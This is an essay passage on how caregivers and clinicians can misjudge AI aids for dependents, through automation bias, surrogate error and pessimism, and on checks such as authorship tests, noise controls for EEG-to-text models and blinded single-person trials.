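| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped the radiologists a great deal when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but made little difference when the suggestion was right. Even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the scans with wrong suggestions. Some of the scans may have been harder to read, so the AI may not account for the whole gap in accuracy. The radiologists had no personal stake in the patients or the system, so hope is a poor explanation for the gap.

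*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing the FDA's assumption that clinicians can protect themselves by reviewing the basis for a recommendation. The researchers gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure and asked for diagnoses. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

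Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. When the model was biased, the highlighted areas could be plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. The clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. This was slightly less than the fall without an explanation, but the difference could have been due to chance. Image-reading software like this would not qualify for the FDA's exemption, and a written reason may be easier to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray. But the experiment shows that clinicians can see the basis for a recommendation and still fail to notice that the recommendation is bad.

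Following AI advice can be reasonable on average. Suppose a hospital does not know whether it has bought the accurate model or the biased one. Based on the figures for models that gave no explanation, its clinicians would gain overall if the chance of a biased model was below 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. That overall gain does little for patients whom the biased model misreads, particularly if it makes the same mistake with every patient like them. A model trained mostly on speaking adults might repeatedly misread disabled children in this way.

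Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Some received correct advice from a language model, and others received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases. The second group scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. The study had no untrained group, so untrained doctors might have done even worse. But these doctors were still susceptible to the bias after being made aware of it, and making people aware is all Article 14 requires of the maker on this point.

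Clinicians can also ignore machines too readily. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed doctors' responses to prescription warnings and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct. But a doctor who has dismissed dozens of irrelevant alerts in a morning may also dismiss an important one. The same doctor could still be too trusting of a fluent diagnosis from an AI.

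Deference to AI is the best-supported failure among clinicians, since experiments have produced it with different tools and tasks, but those experiments mostly used brief cases with a known answer. A speech therapist who follows a child for two years has more time to notice that a communication aid is wrong. She has also recommended the aid, though, and may be as slow to recognise failure as the psychotherapists who hardly ever predicted that a client would get worse. Experiments with radiologists can't show whether the extra time affects her judgment more than having recommended the aid does.

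### Relatives who guess wrong

Judging an AI system for someone else also means judging what that person would want. Medical researchers have studied this by asking patients which treatments they would choose in various situations, then asking a relative or other surrogate to predict the answers. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

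The surrogates' 68% accuracy was better than the 50% expected from guessing between two equally likely answers, but they were wrong in nearly a third of cases. If 70% of patients would refuse a particular treatment, a stranger who always predicted "refuse" would be slightly more accurate than the surrogates without knowing anything about the patient.

Patients had often chosen their surrogates, and some had discussed their wishes with them, but the review found that neither made the surrogates' predictions more accurate. *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (2001), a randomised trial by Ditto, Danks and colleagues, had tested whether discussion helped, with 401 older patients and their surrogates. Some surrogates saw a document in which the patient had recorded their wishes, and some also discussed it with the patient. They predicted no better than surrogates who had done neither.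 *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues, 2001) suggests one reason. The surrogates' predictions were closer to what they would want for themselves than to what the patients wanted.

Later work on longer conversations is more encouraging. In *Advance Care Planning and End-of-Life Decision Making in Dialysis* (2015), Song, Ward and colleagues had trained nurses lead structured discussions between dialysis patients and their surrogates. A year later, these pairs were more likely to agree on the goals of care than pairs who received usual care. However, agreement is not quite the same as accurate prediction, because a patient may also adopt the surrogate's view.

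The surrogates in these studies were predicting the choices of adults who could answer for themselves, so researchers could check the predictions. A daughter choosing a robot companion for her father with advanced dementia can at least remember how he felt about pets and gadgets. The mother of a boy who has never spoken has no earlier statements to go on and may rely even more on what she would want in his place. She could reasonably be expected to do worse than 68%, but the studies can't establish that.

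### Caregivers who are too gloomy

Caregivers can also err towards pessimism. In *Determinants of Child-Parent Agreement in Quality-of-Life Reports* (2007), White-Koning, Arnaud and colleagues compared the answers of 500 European children with cerebral palsy, aged eight to twelve, with those of their parents. The children rated their own lives more highly than their parents did in eight of ten areas. Parents gave higher ratings for money, and the two groups agreed on mood. Parents under more stress tended to give lower ratings relative to their child's.

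*Quality of Life of Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Sheldrick, Neger and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar pattern among autistic teenagers. Parents rated their teenagers' lives less favourably than the teenagers did, but their ratings moved closer to the teenagers' own when researchers asked them to answer as they thought their child would. The parents apparently knew that their children saw things differently, so part of the gap was disagreement about what makes a good life rather than a failure to understand the child.

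The gap also appears in dementia. Logsdon, Gibbons and colleagues (2002), in *Assessing Quality of Life in Older Adults With Cognitive Impairment*, found that caregivers rated quality of life lower than the people they cared for did. Someone with dementia may overlook their own difficulties, and a caregiver may see losses that the person no longer minds. No instrument can show whose rating is right, although the person living the life has a strong claim to be heard. All these studies necessarily leave out people who could not complete a questionnaire, who are the most likely to depend on a caregiver's rating.

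A pessimistic overseer could see an AI companion as a sad substitute for visitors and take it away from a resident who enjoys it. She could also accept a poor product because she thinks the resident has little left to lose.

The same parent can be too gloomy about her child's life and too hopeful about what an AI does for it. Suppose a girl would rate her life at 70 out of 100 both before and after her family buys an AI companion. Her mother, exhausted and worried, rates her daughter's life at 50 before the purchase, then at 62 afterwards because she is hopeful about the companion. A researcher who looked only at the change would call the mother too optimistic, because she reports a 12-point gain when there was none. One who compared only the final ratings would call her too pessimistic, because her rating is still 8 points below her daughter's.

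## Checks that do not depend on the overseer's impression

This mother needs a comparison that her hopes cannot influence. Telling her to be more objective would not help much, because she has only her own impression to go on. The right comparison depends on the mistake she might be making. A test of who wrote a message can show who chose the words on a tablet, but checking whether a robot calms anyone requires a blinded rating of its effects.

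### Testing who wrote a message

An authorship test is needed when caregivers help produce messages. In *Whose Voice Is It?*, a guide for families and professionals, Elleseff (2026) explains how to run a fair message-passing test for facilitated communication (FC) and assisted spelling. The evaluator should have no stake in whether the method works, and should define success beforehand, run repeated trials, and film both people and the board.

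In a test of an AI aid, neither the helper nor the language model can have information about the answer. Leo, for example, uses a tablet that offers him four spoken replies. A tester shows him one of four toys in another room, with the tablet off and his father elsewhere. Leo then returns to his father, who asks what he saw, and the tablet shows pictures of the four toys in positions the tester has shuffled. They do this ten times, with the toy picked at random each time. A boy who always presses the top left picture, or always the dog because he likes dogs, will be right about a quarter of the time. He would get six or more right by luck in only about 2% of such tests, so six is a reasonable pass mark if the tester sets it in advance.

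The tester also runs ten rounds in which Leo's father has seen the toy and the tablet has heard its name. If Leo scores nine in those rounds but only two when nobody else knows the answer, his father or the software is probably supplying it. If he scores two in both sets, he may not understand the pictures or the game, and the tester learns little about his other messages.

The test uses facts because a tester can check them and because, as Griffiths and colleagues point out, a child like Leo may still be forming the opinions he would express. He might not be able to say how he felt about swimming but still be able to report a toy bus. For someone who can spell, the hidden item could be an unfamiliar name, which a model would struggle to predict. Frisch and colleagues say that an aid has to let people enter such words anyway.

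A pass would show that Leo can report something with his tablet, but not that every later sentence is reliable. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (2026) warns that models often misinterpret ambiguous input when they lack context.

### Taking the person out

Another way to test an aid is to see what it produces without input from its user. Researchers have done this with systems that use a language model to turn EEG, a recording of electrical activity at the scalp, into sentences. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) found that models scored about the same on random noise as on real brain recordings. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) repeated the comparison on a widely used set of recordings and again found no statistically significant difference. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026), one model still produced grammatical but empty sentences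 when given pure noise.

A system that uses the person's signal should do much worse on noise, and some do. On a new benchmark in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, scores fell sharply when noise replaced the recordings. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) repeats a recommendation that developers show their models do better on real recordings than on noise before claiming to have decoded anything from the brain.

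The maker of a communication aid could run a similar test cheaply. The software would replay each question from Leo's week with a random press in place of his own, and print both sets of answers. His grandmother, who wasn't there, would then try to pick out the real ones. If she did no better than guessing, the family could not treat sensible-sounding answers as evidence that Leo meant them. He might still have meant some of them, and the hidden toys could help establish that. The evidence for these tests comes from FC and brain recordings, so researchers still need to find out how well they work with children and AI aids.

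### Ratings by people who do not know the date

When a caregiver's rating is unreliable, someone else can rate the dependent from video without knowing when it was filmed. *Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial of the WHO Caregiver Skills Training* describes a trial in Italy that used this method. Researchers filmed parents and autistic children playing at home for about twelve minutes before a training programme, just after it and three months later. Two psychologists rated ten minutes of each recording without knowing the study's hypotheses, which group the family was in or which visit they were watching. They had practised until their scores agreed with an expert's.

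A family could do the same with a home robot, with a few precautions. The robot should be out of the shot, since the coders in the PARO trial could see whether the seal was moving. The family should film at fixed times, because a hopeful parent may otherwise film when things are going well. Somebody outside the family should remove the dates and shuffle the clips. Families can also film breakfast and bedtime, which visiting observers in the ADHD trials often missed. However, a child may not want a camera there and may have no way to say so.

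Some behaviour is too rare or too private to film. In *Understanding Repetitive Behaviours*, a trial of a group for parents of young autistic children, parents named two behaviours that caused problems and described them in recorded interviews. Researchers turned the interviews into short written accounts, and experts who did not know which families had attended the group rated the change on a nine-point scale. The experts judge the change instead of the parents, but their ratings still depend on what the parents noticed and mentioned. If a father calls a small change a breakthrough, the experts can rate it as small, but they cannot account for bad days he has stopped noticing.

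### Eight weeks with one child

Blinded video shows whether a child has changed, but not whether the AI caused the change. Kennedy Krieger Institute's *Evaluating Treatments* warns parents that autistic children have good and bad weeks whatever treatment they are on. A single-person trial deals with this by switching the treatment on and off in random order.

Suppose Nadia, who is seven, often screams in the evening. Her parents are considering an AI app that listens to her and changes the music and lighting when it detects that she is getting upset. A sham version looks the same and makes as many changes, but at random times. Nadia has each version for four weeks. A computer chooses the order at random, and her parents do not see it. They record every outburst, defined beforehand as at least a minute of screaming.

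| Week | Version | Outbursts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sham | 12 |
| 2 | Real | 8 |
| 3 | Real | 7 |
| 4 | Sham | 11 |
| 5 | Real | 9 |
| 6 | Sham | 13 |
| 7 | Sham | 10 |
| 8 | Real | 6 |

The four weeks with the real app were the four with the fewest outbursts. Nadia averaged 7.5 outbursts a week with the real app and 11.5 a week without it.

The computer could have chosen four weeks out of eight in 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70 ways. If the two versions had the same effect, Nadia would have had the same good and bad weeks whichever order the computer drew, and only one of the 70 orders would have put the real app in the four best. The probability of a perfect match by chance is therefore 1/70, or about 0.014. This holds even if Nadia was getting better anyway, because steady improvement would produce a perfect match only in the one order that put all four real weeks last. The 0.014 is calculated by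 assuming the app is useless, so it can't be read as the probability that the app is useless.

Three matches out of four are much weaker evidence. Of the 70 possible orders, 16 put the real app in exactly three of the four best weeks and one puts it in all four, so the chance of three or more matches is 17/70, or 24%. An eight-week trial can therefore confirm a large, steady effect but will often miss a small one. Twelve weeks would allow 924 orders, but the family might be worn out by then. *Blueprint for clinical N-of-1 strategies with off-label precision treatments in monogenic epilepsies* recommends drawing the order separately within each cycle, which spreads the two conditions evenly over time. If Nadia had one real and one sham week in every fortnight, only 16 orders would be possible, and the chance of a perfect match would be about 6%.

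Now suppose the app is useless, Nadia has ten outbursts every week, and her parents know which version is running. In the real weeks they leave out two doubtful outbursts as "just grumbling", while in the sham weeks they count everything. They therefore record eight outbursts in every real week and ten in every sham week. Their diary would match perfectly under any of the 70 orders, so a useless app would produce a perfect match with probability 1 instead of 1/70.

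Suppose the parents initially think there is a 50% chance that the app works. In a blinded trial, the probability of a perfect match is 70% if the app works and 1/70 if it doesn't. After a perfect match, they should be 98% sure that it works (0.7 / (0.7 + 1/70)). If they knew the order and would have recorded a perfect match whether or not the app worked, they should still be at 50%, even though their table of results would look just as impressive.

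Someone with no stake in the app should therefore keep the order secret and ask the parents each week which version they think is running and why. The blinding has failed if they guess correctly because the sham's lights flicker differently, but not if they guess correctly because Nadia is calmer.

### What happened when families tried it

*Clonazepam repurposing in ARID1B patients through conventional RCT and N-of-1 trials* (Van der Sluijs, Safai Pour and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of this kind of trial in the Netherlands with people who have variants of the gene *ARID1B*, a common cause of intellectual disability. Fifteen patients first completed a blinded comparison of clonazepam, a sedative, with a placebo. Parents reported improvement in seven patients and worsening in six with the drug, but no change in thirteen with the placebo, so it would be unfair to assume that parents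 see progress everywhere.

Three families asked to continue with clonazepam before anyone knew the results. Each family agreed goals for the patient with the researchers, and the patient then had four weeks of placebo, six blinded weeks and four weeks of clonazepam. The family knew what the patient was taking in the first and last periods, but only the pharmacy knew when the switch from placebo to drug happened during the blinded weeks. The researchers saw clear expectation bias in one patient's scores during the last, unblinded period. Two patients slept better, and one of them may also have behaved slightly better. Smartwatches had recorded more deep sleep with the drug in the earlier comparison, which supports what the parents noticed.

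The families of those two patients then chose to stop the drug, and the third family took time to consider. These parents had asked for more of the treatment, so it is encouraging that some could give it up after seeing a careful test, although three families are very few. The design was also weaker than Nadia's because the drug always came after the placebo and the pharmacy had only a few possible dates for the switch. A patient who was improving anyway could have looked like a success.

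There is less evidence that such trials leave people better off. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) found twelve studies that compared patients who had a single-person trial with patients who had usual care. Of the eight with published results, only one found a benefit on its main outcome, how acceptable parents found medication for ADHD, and it had not properly randomised its patients. Others reported smaller gains, such as patients taking less medication or parents being more satisfied with care. Most of the studies were too small to settle the matter.

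### Carry-over, and when a sham is impossible or wrong

Nadia's trial works only if the app's effect ends soon after use stops. If a good week with the real version also makes the following sham week calmer, the difference between them shrinks and the family may abandon a useful app. Drug researchers leave time for the effect to wear off. In *Central nervous system stimulants for secondary attention deficit-hyperactivity disorder*, each treatment lasts a week and the first two days do not count. *Methylphenidate for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in patients with Smith–Magenis syndrome* follows every week of drug or placebo with a week without treatment.

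Waiting for the effect to fade does not help when it is supposed to last, as with a tutor. A family can then randomise the lessons instead of the weeks. If a storytelling robot is meant to teach vocabulary, a researcher could list eight unfamiliar words, let the robot teach four chosen at random, and have someone who doesn't know which four test the child on all eight. There are again 70 ways to choose the four words. The parents should not know which words were taught either, because they may practise them with the child.

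Some systems have no convincing sham. Anyone can see whether a robot is moving, so the best a care home can do is switch it on and off in random weeks and have blinded raters judge the residents when it is out of sight. Another option is to compare two working products, but equal results could mean that both helped or both failed, according to the epilepsy blueprint. Having everyone use a sham first is no substitute, since *Large multicenter randomized trials in autism* reports that placebo lead-ins have had limited success in autism trials.

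A sham can also be unethical. A communication aid that secretly spoke random words would say things the child didn't mean and might teach her that talking is pointless. Switching off a seizure alarm in alternate weeks could kill someone. A fair trial of a communication aid would compare it with the child's existing picture board, which she should be able to reach throughout. Taking an AI companion away from someone who has grown attached to it is harder to judge. It may be better to run that trial in the first weeks, before the attachment forms.

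### Training people to give better ratings

If a caregiver has to do the rating, training may make it more accurate. *Placebo response mitigation with a participant-focused psychoeducational procedure* (Cohen, Hassman and colleagues, 2020) tested a three-minute script with 137 adults who had depression or a psychotic illness with depressive symptoms. They all believed they had an even chance of getting a new antidepressant, but everyone got a placebo. Before rating their symptoms, half heard the script, which said that nobody expected them to feel better or worse and that the drug might not work. Of these, 37% reported a meaningful improvement over two weeks, compared with 69% of the others, and the two groups' average scores differed by 0.40 standard deviations.

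The people who heard the script also reported fewer side effects in the first week, 12.5% against 28.1%. Nobody received an active drug, so a drug could not have caused those side effects, and the study can't show whether trained people would still notice a treatment that worked. In real use, the same script might discourage a parent from mentioning real harm.

Treister, Lawal and colleagues (2018), in *Accurate pain reporting training diminishes the placebo response*, gave people practice instead of a warning. Patients with painful nerve damage from diabetes rated pressure on a thumbnail, then saw how closely their ratings had followed the actual pressure. In the trial that followed, trained patients' pain fell by 0.29 points on a ten-point scale while they took a placebo, compared with 1.48 points for untrained patients. By the end of the study, about five weeks after training, the trained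 patients were no longer significantly more accurate. The drug did not beat placebo on the main measure, so it is again uncertain whether training helps people recognise real benefit.

Both studies trained adults to report on themselves. Training for parents could use videos of other people's children, with scores agreed by experts, and repeat the practice every few weeks. Such training would be a poor safeguard against steering a child's messages, because students who had just watched facilitated communication being debunked gave their partner less credit for the answers but supplied as many themselves as before.

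### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule protects against a caregiver extending a trial until the results look good. In the earlier example, a father who wanted an AI app to work had a 75% chance of approving a useless one because he demanded less evidence for success than for failure. Suppose he instead writes down that he will judge the app after exactly 20 days and keep it only if at least 15 are good. If good and bad days are equally likely with a useless app, it will pass about 2% of the time.

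An app that raised the share of good days from 50% to 60% would still fail this rule about seven times in eight, so a father who would value such a small gain needs a longer trial. The rule also doesn't account for regression to the mean. A child who starts the app in a bad month may have 15 good days out of 20 even if the app doesn't help.

Writing the rule also makes a family say what the app is for before they start. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* includes defining the outcomes in its first planning step. If parents buy a robot to help their son speak and later praise it for making him cheerful, the written goal will at least show that their goal has changed. They may have good reason to change it, but they then need to test separately whether the robot makes him more cheerful.

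There is no direct evidence that such rules make hopeful caregivers stop sooner. The closest research concerns planned breaks from treatment. *Intentional Discontinuation of Psychostimulants Used to Treat ADHD in Youth* found 13 randomised trials in which children stopped taking stimulants, seven of them designed to see whether symptoms returned. On the day they buy an AI system, a family could similarly schedule a two-week break from it.

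### An advocate, and the dependent's own refusal

Somebody has to insist on these checks when the family does not want them. The outcome of Boynton's case depended on a guardian who asked for a test. In the Wendrow case, nobody acted on the precautions that the FC trainer had explained to the girl's guardian. An advocate therefore needs the power to demand a test, access to the system's records and time alone with the dependent. The evidence that advocates help consists of cases like these, and nobody has compared families with and without one.

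Elleseff rightly wants the evaluator to have no stake in the result, since a campaigner against spelling could be as reluctant to see a pass as a mother is to see a failure. Her guide is less careful when it lists blaming a failed test on anxiety as a warning sign. That is fair when a provider does so every time, but an evaluator who starts by assuming that anxiety is an excuse may miss a child who really is frightened.

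The dependent's own objections are another check. Van der Sluijs and colleagues ran their trials under a Dutch code of conduct on how people with mental disabilities express objection, and one patient left on the fourth day of clonazepam after becoming agitated at home and school. For an AI system, a caregiver can list beforehand what the dependent does when content, tired or upset. Everyone who uses the system with the dependent should stop when the dependent pushes it away, leaves or presses "End", without first working out what the dependent means. How often the dependent chooses the robot over another toy is also useful evidence.

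If a dependent refuses to continue a session, that day's session should end, but the refusal is not enough to establish whether the system works. A child may love a tutor that teaches her nothing, or resist one that would help her if it spoke more quietly.

### Insult, tiredness and lost knowledge

Disabled people have reason to resent being asked to prove that their words are their own. But *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)* (Griffiths, Slaughter and Waller, 2024) describes a consultation in which people from the communication-aid community themselves said that users must truly author AI output. Makers can do much of the testing on their products before selling them. Tests of individual users should depend on what is at stake and on what the person has already shown. Weinberg, who types for himself, should not have to identify toys before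 ordering lunch. A message consenting to surgery does need a test if it appears only with a helper or an AI.

Anxiety does not explain the pattern of failures in FC tests, but a test can still upset the person taking it. If it does, the tester should stop. The messages then remain unverified, which does not mean they are false. If a message mentions abuse, Elleseff advises following safeguarding rules and looking for other evidence.

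Pease and Griffiths (2026), in *Expressing Authentic Voice within Co-Creative AI Partnerships*, propose the gentler measure of whether users feel they have expressed themselves authentically. That suits people who can answer the question, but Leo's father would have to answer for him, so the check would again depend on the father's impression.

Single-person trials burden families. The Smith–Magenis protocol takes about fifteen weeks. In *Aggregated n-of-1 trials of central nervous system stimulants versus placebo*, a pilot study with brain-injured children, only half completed the trial, and five eligible children never started because their teachers did not consent. One child dropped out because the treatment was thought, correctly, to be working. Patients interviewed for *Me's me and you's you* considered single-person trials logical and fair, but they were deciding about their own treatment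 and were not looking after a dependent.

Software can do some of this work by switching versions, hiding the order and counting presses. Families should save the full procedure for systems that are expensive, risky or take up many hours of a child's week. A free game that a child enjoys does not need eight weeks of record-keeping. Fewer parents would have to run their own trials if companies ran proper controlled ones before selling a treatment.

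The objection about lost knowledge is the strongest, because caregivers see things that no clinic can. *Cord-Derived Stem Cells for Pediatric Autism Spectrum Disorder* notes that they are typically the first to notice changes in sleep, irritability or communication. But noticing a change first doesn't mean they know its cause. Siafis and colleagues call for autism measures that do not depend *solely* on caregivers, which would still leave caregivers a large role.

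### Who should do what

In a study by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists who tried overseeing an AI marking system wanted a clear understanding of their role and tasks. Caregivers rarely get this and usually end up doing everything.

Caregivers should remain responsible for spotting distress, with the authority to stop the system at once. A false alarm may mean losing an evening's use, while missed distress could let harm continue for months. Caregivers should also supply context, as the Korean mother did when she explained that her son was afraid of heights. They should set the goals, because a stranger can't know that a family would give up a dozen new words for one quiet night. They can also record facts. In *Dietary supplements for aggressive behaviour in people with intellectual disabilities*, support staff logged incidents every day without knowing who was taking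 the real supplements.

Someone other than the caregiver should judge whether the system achieved the goals, using the logs, the shuffled video or the results of a blinded trial. Someone else should also confirm whose words the messages are, because a facilitator cannot feel herself steering and a parent who wrote an aid's profile may not recognise his own beliefs when the aid speaks them. A speech-language pathologist with no stake in the product would be best, but a family that can't find one can still ask a neighbour to choose the toy and keep the score.
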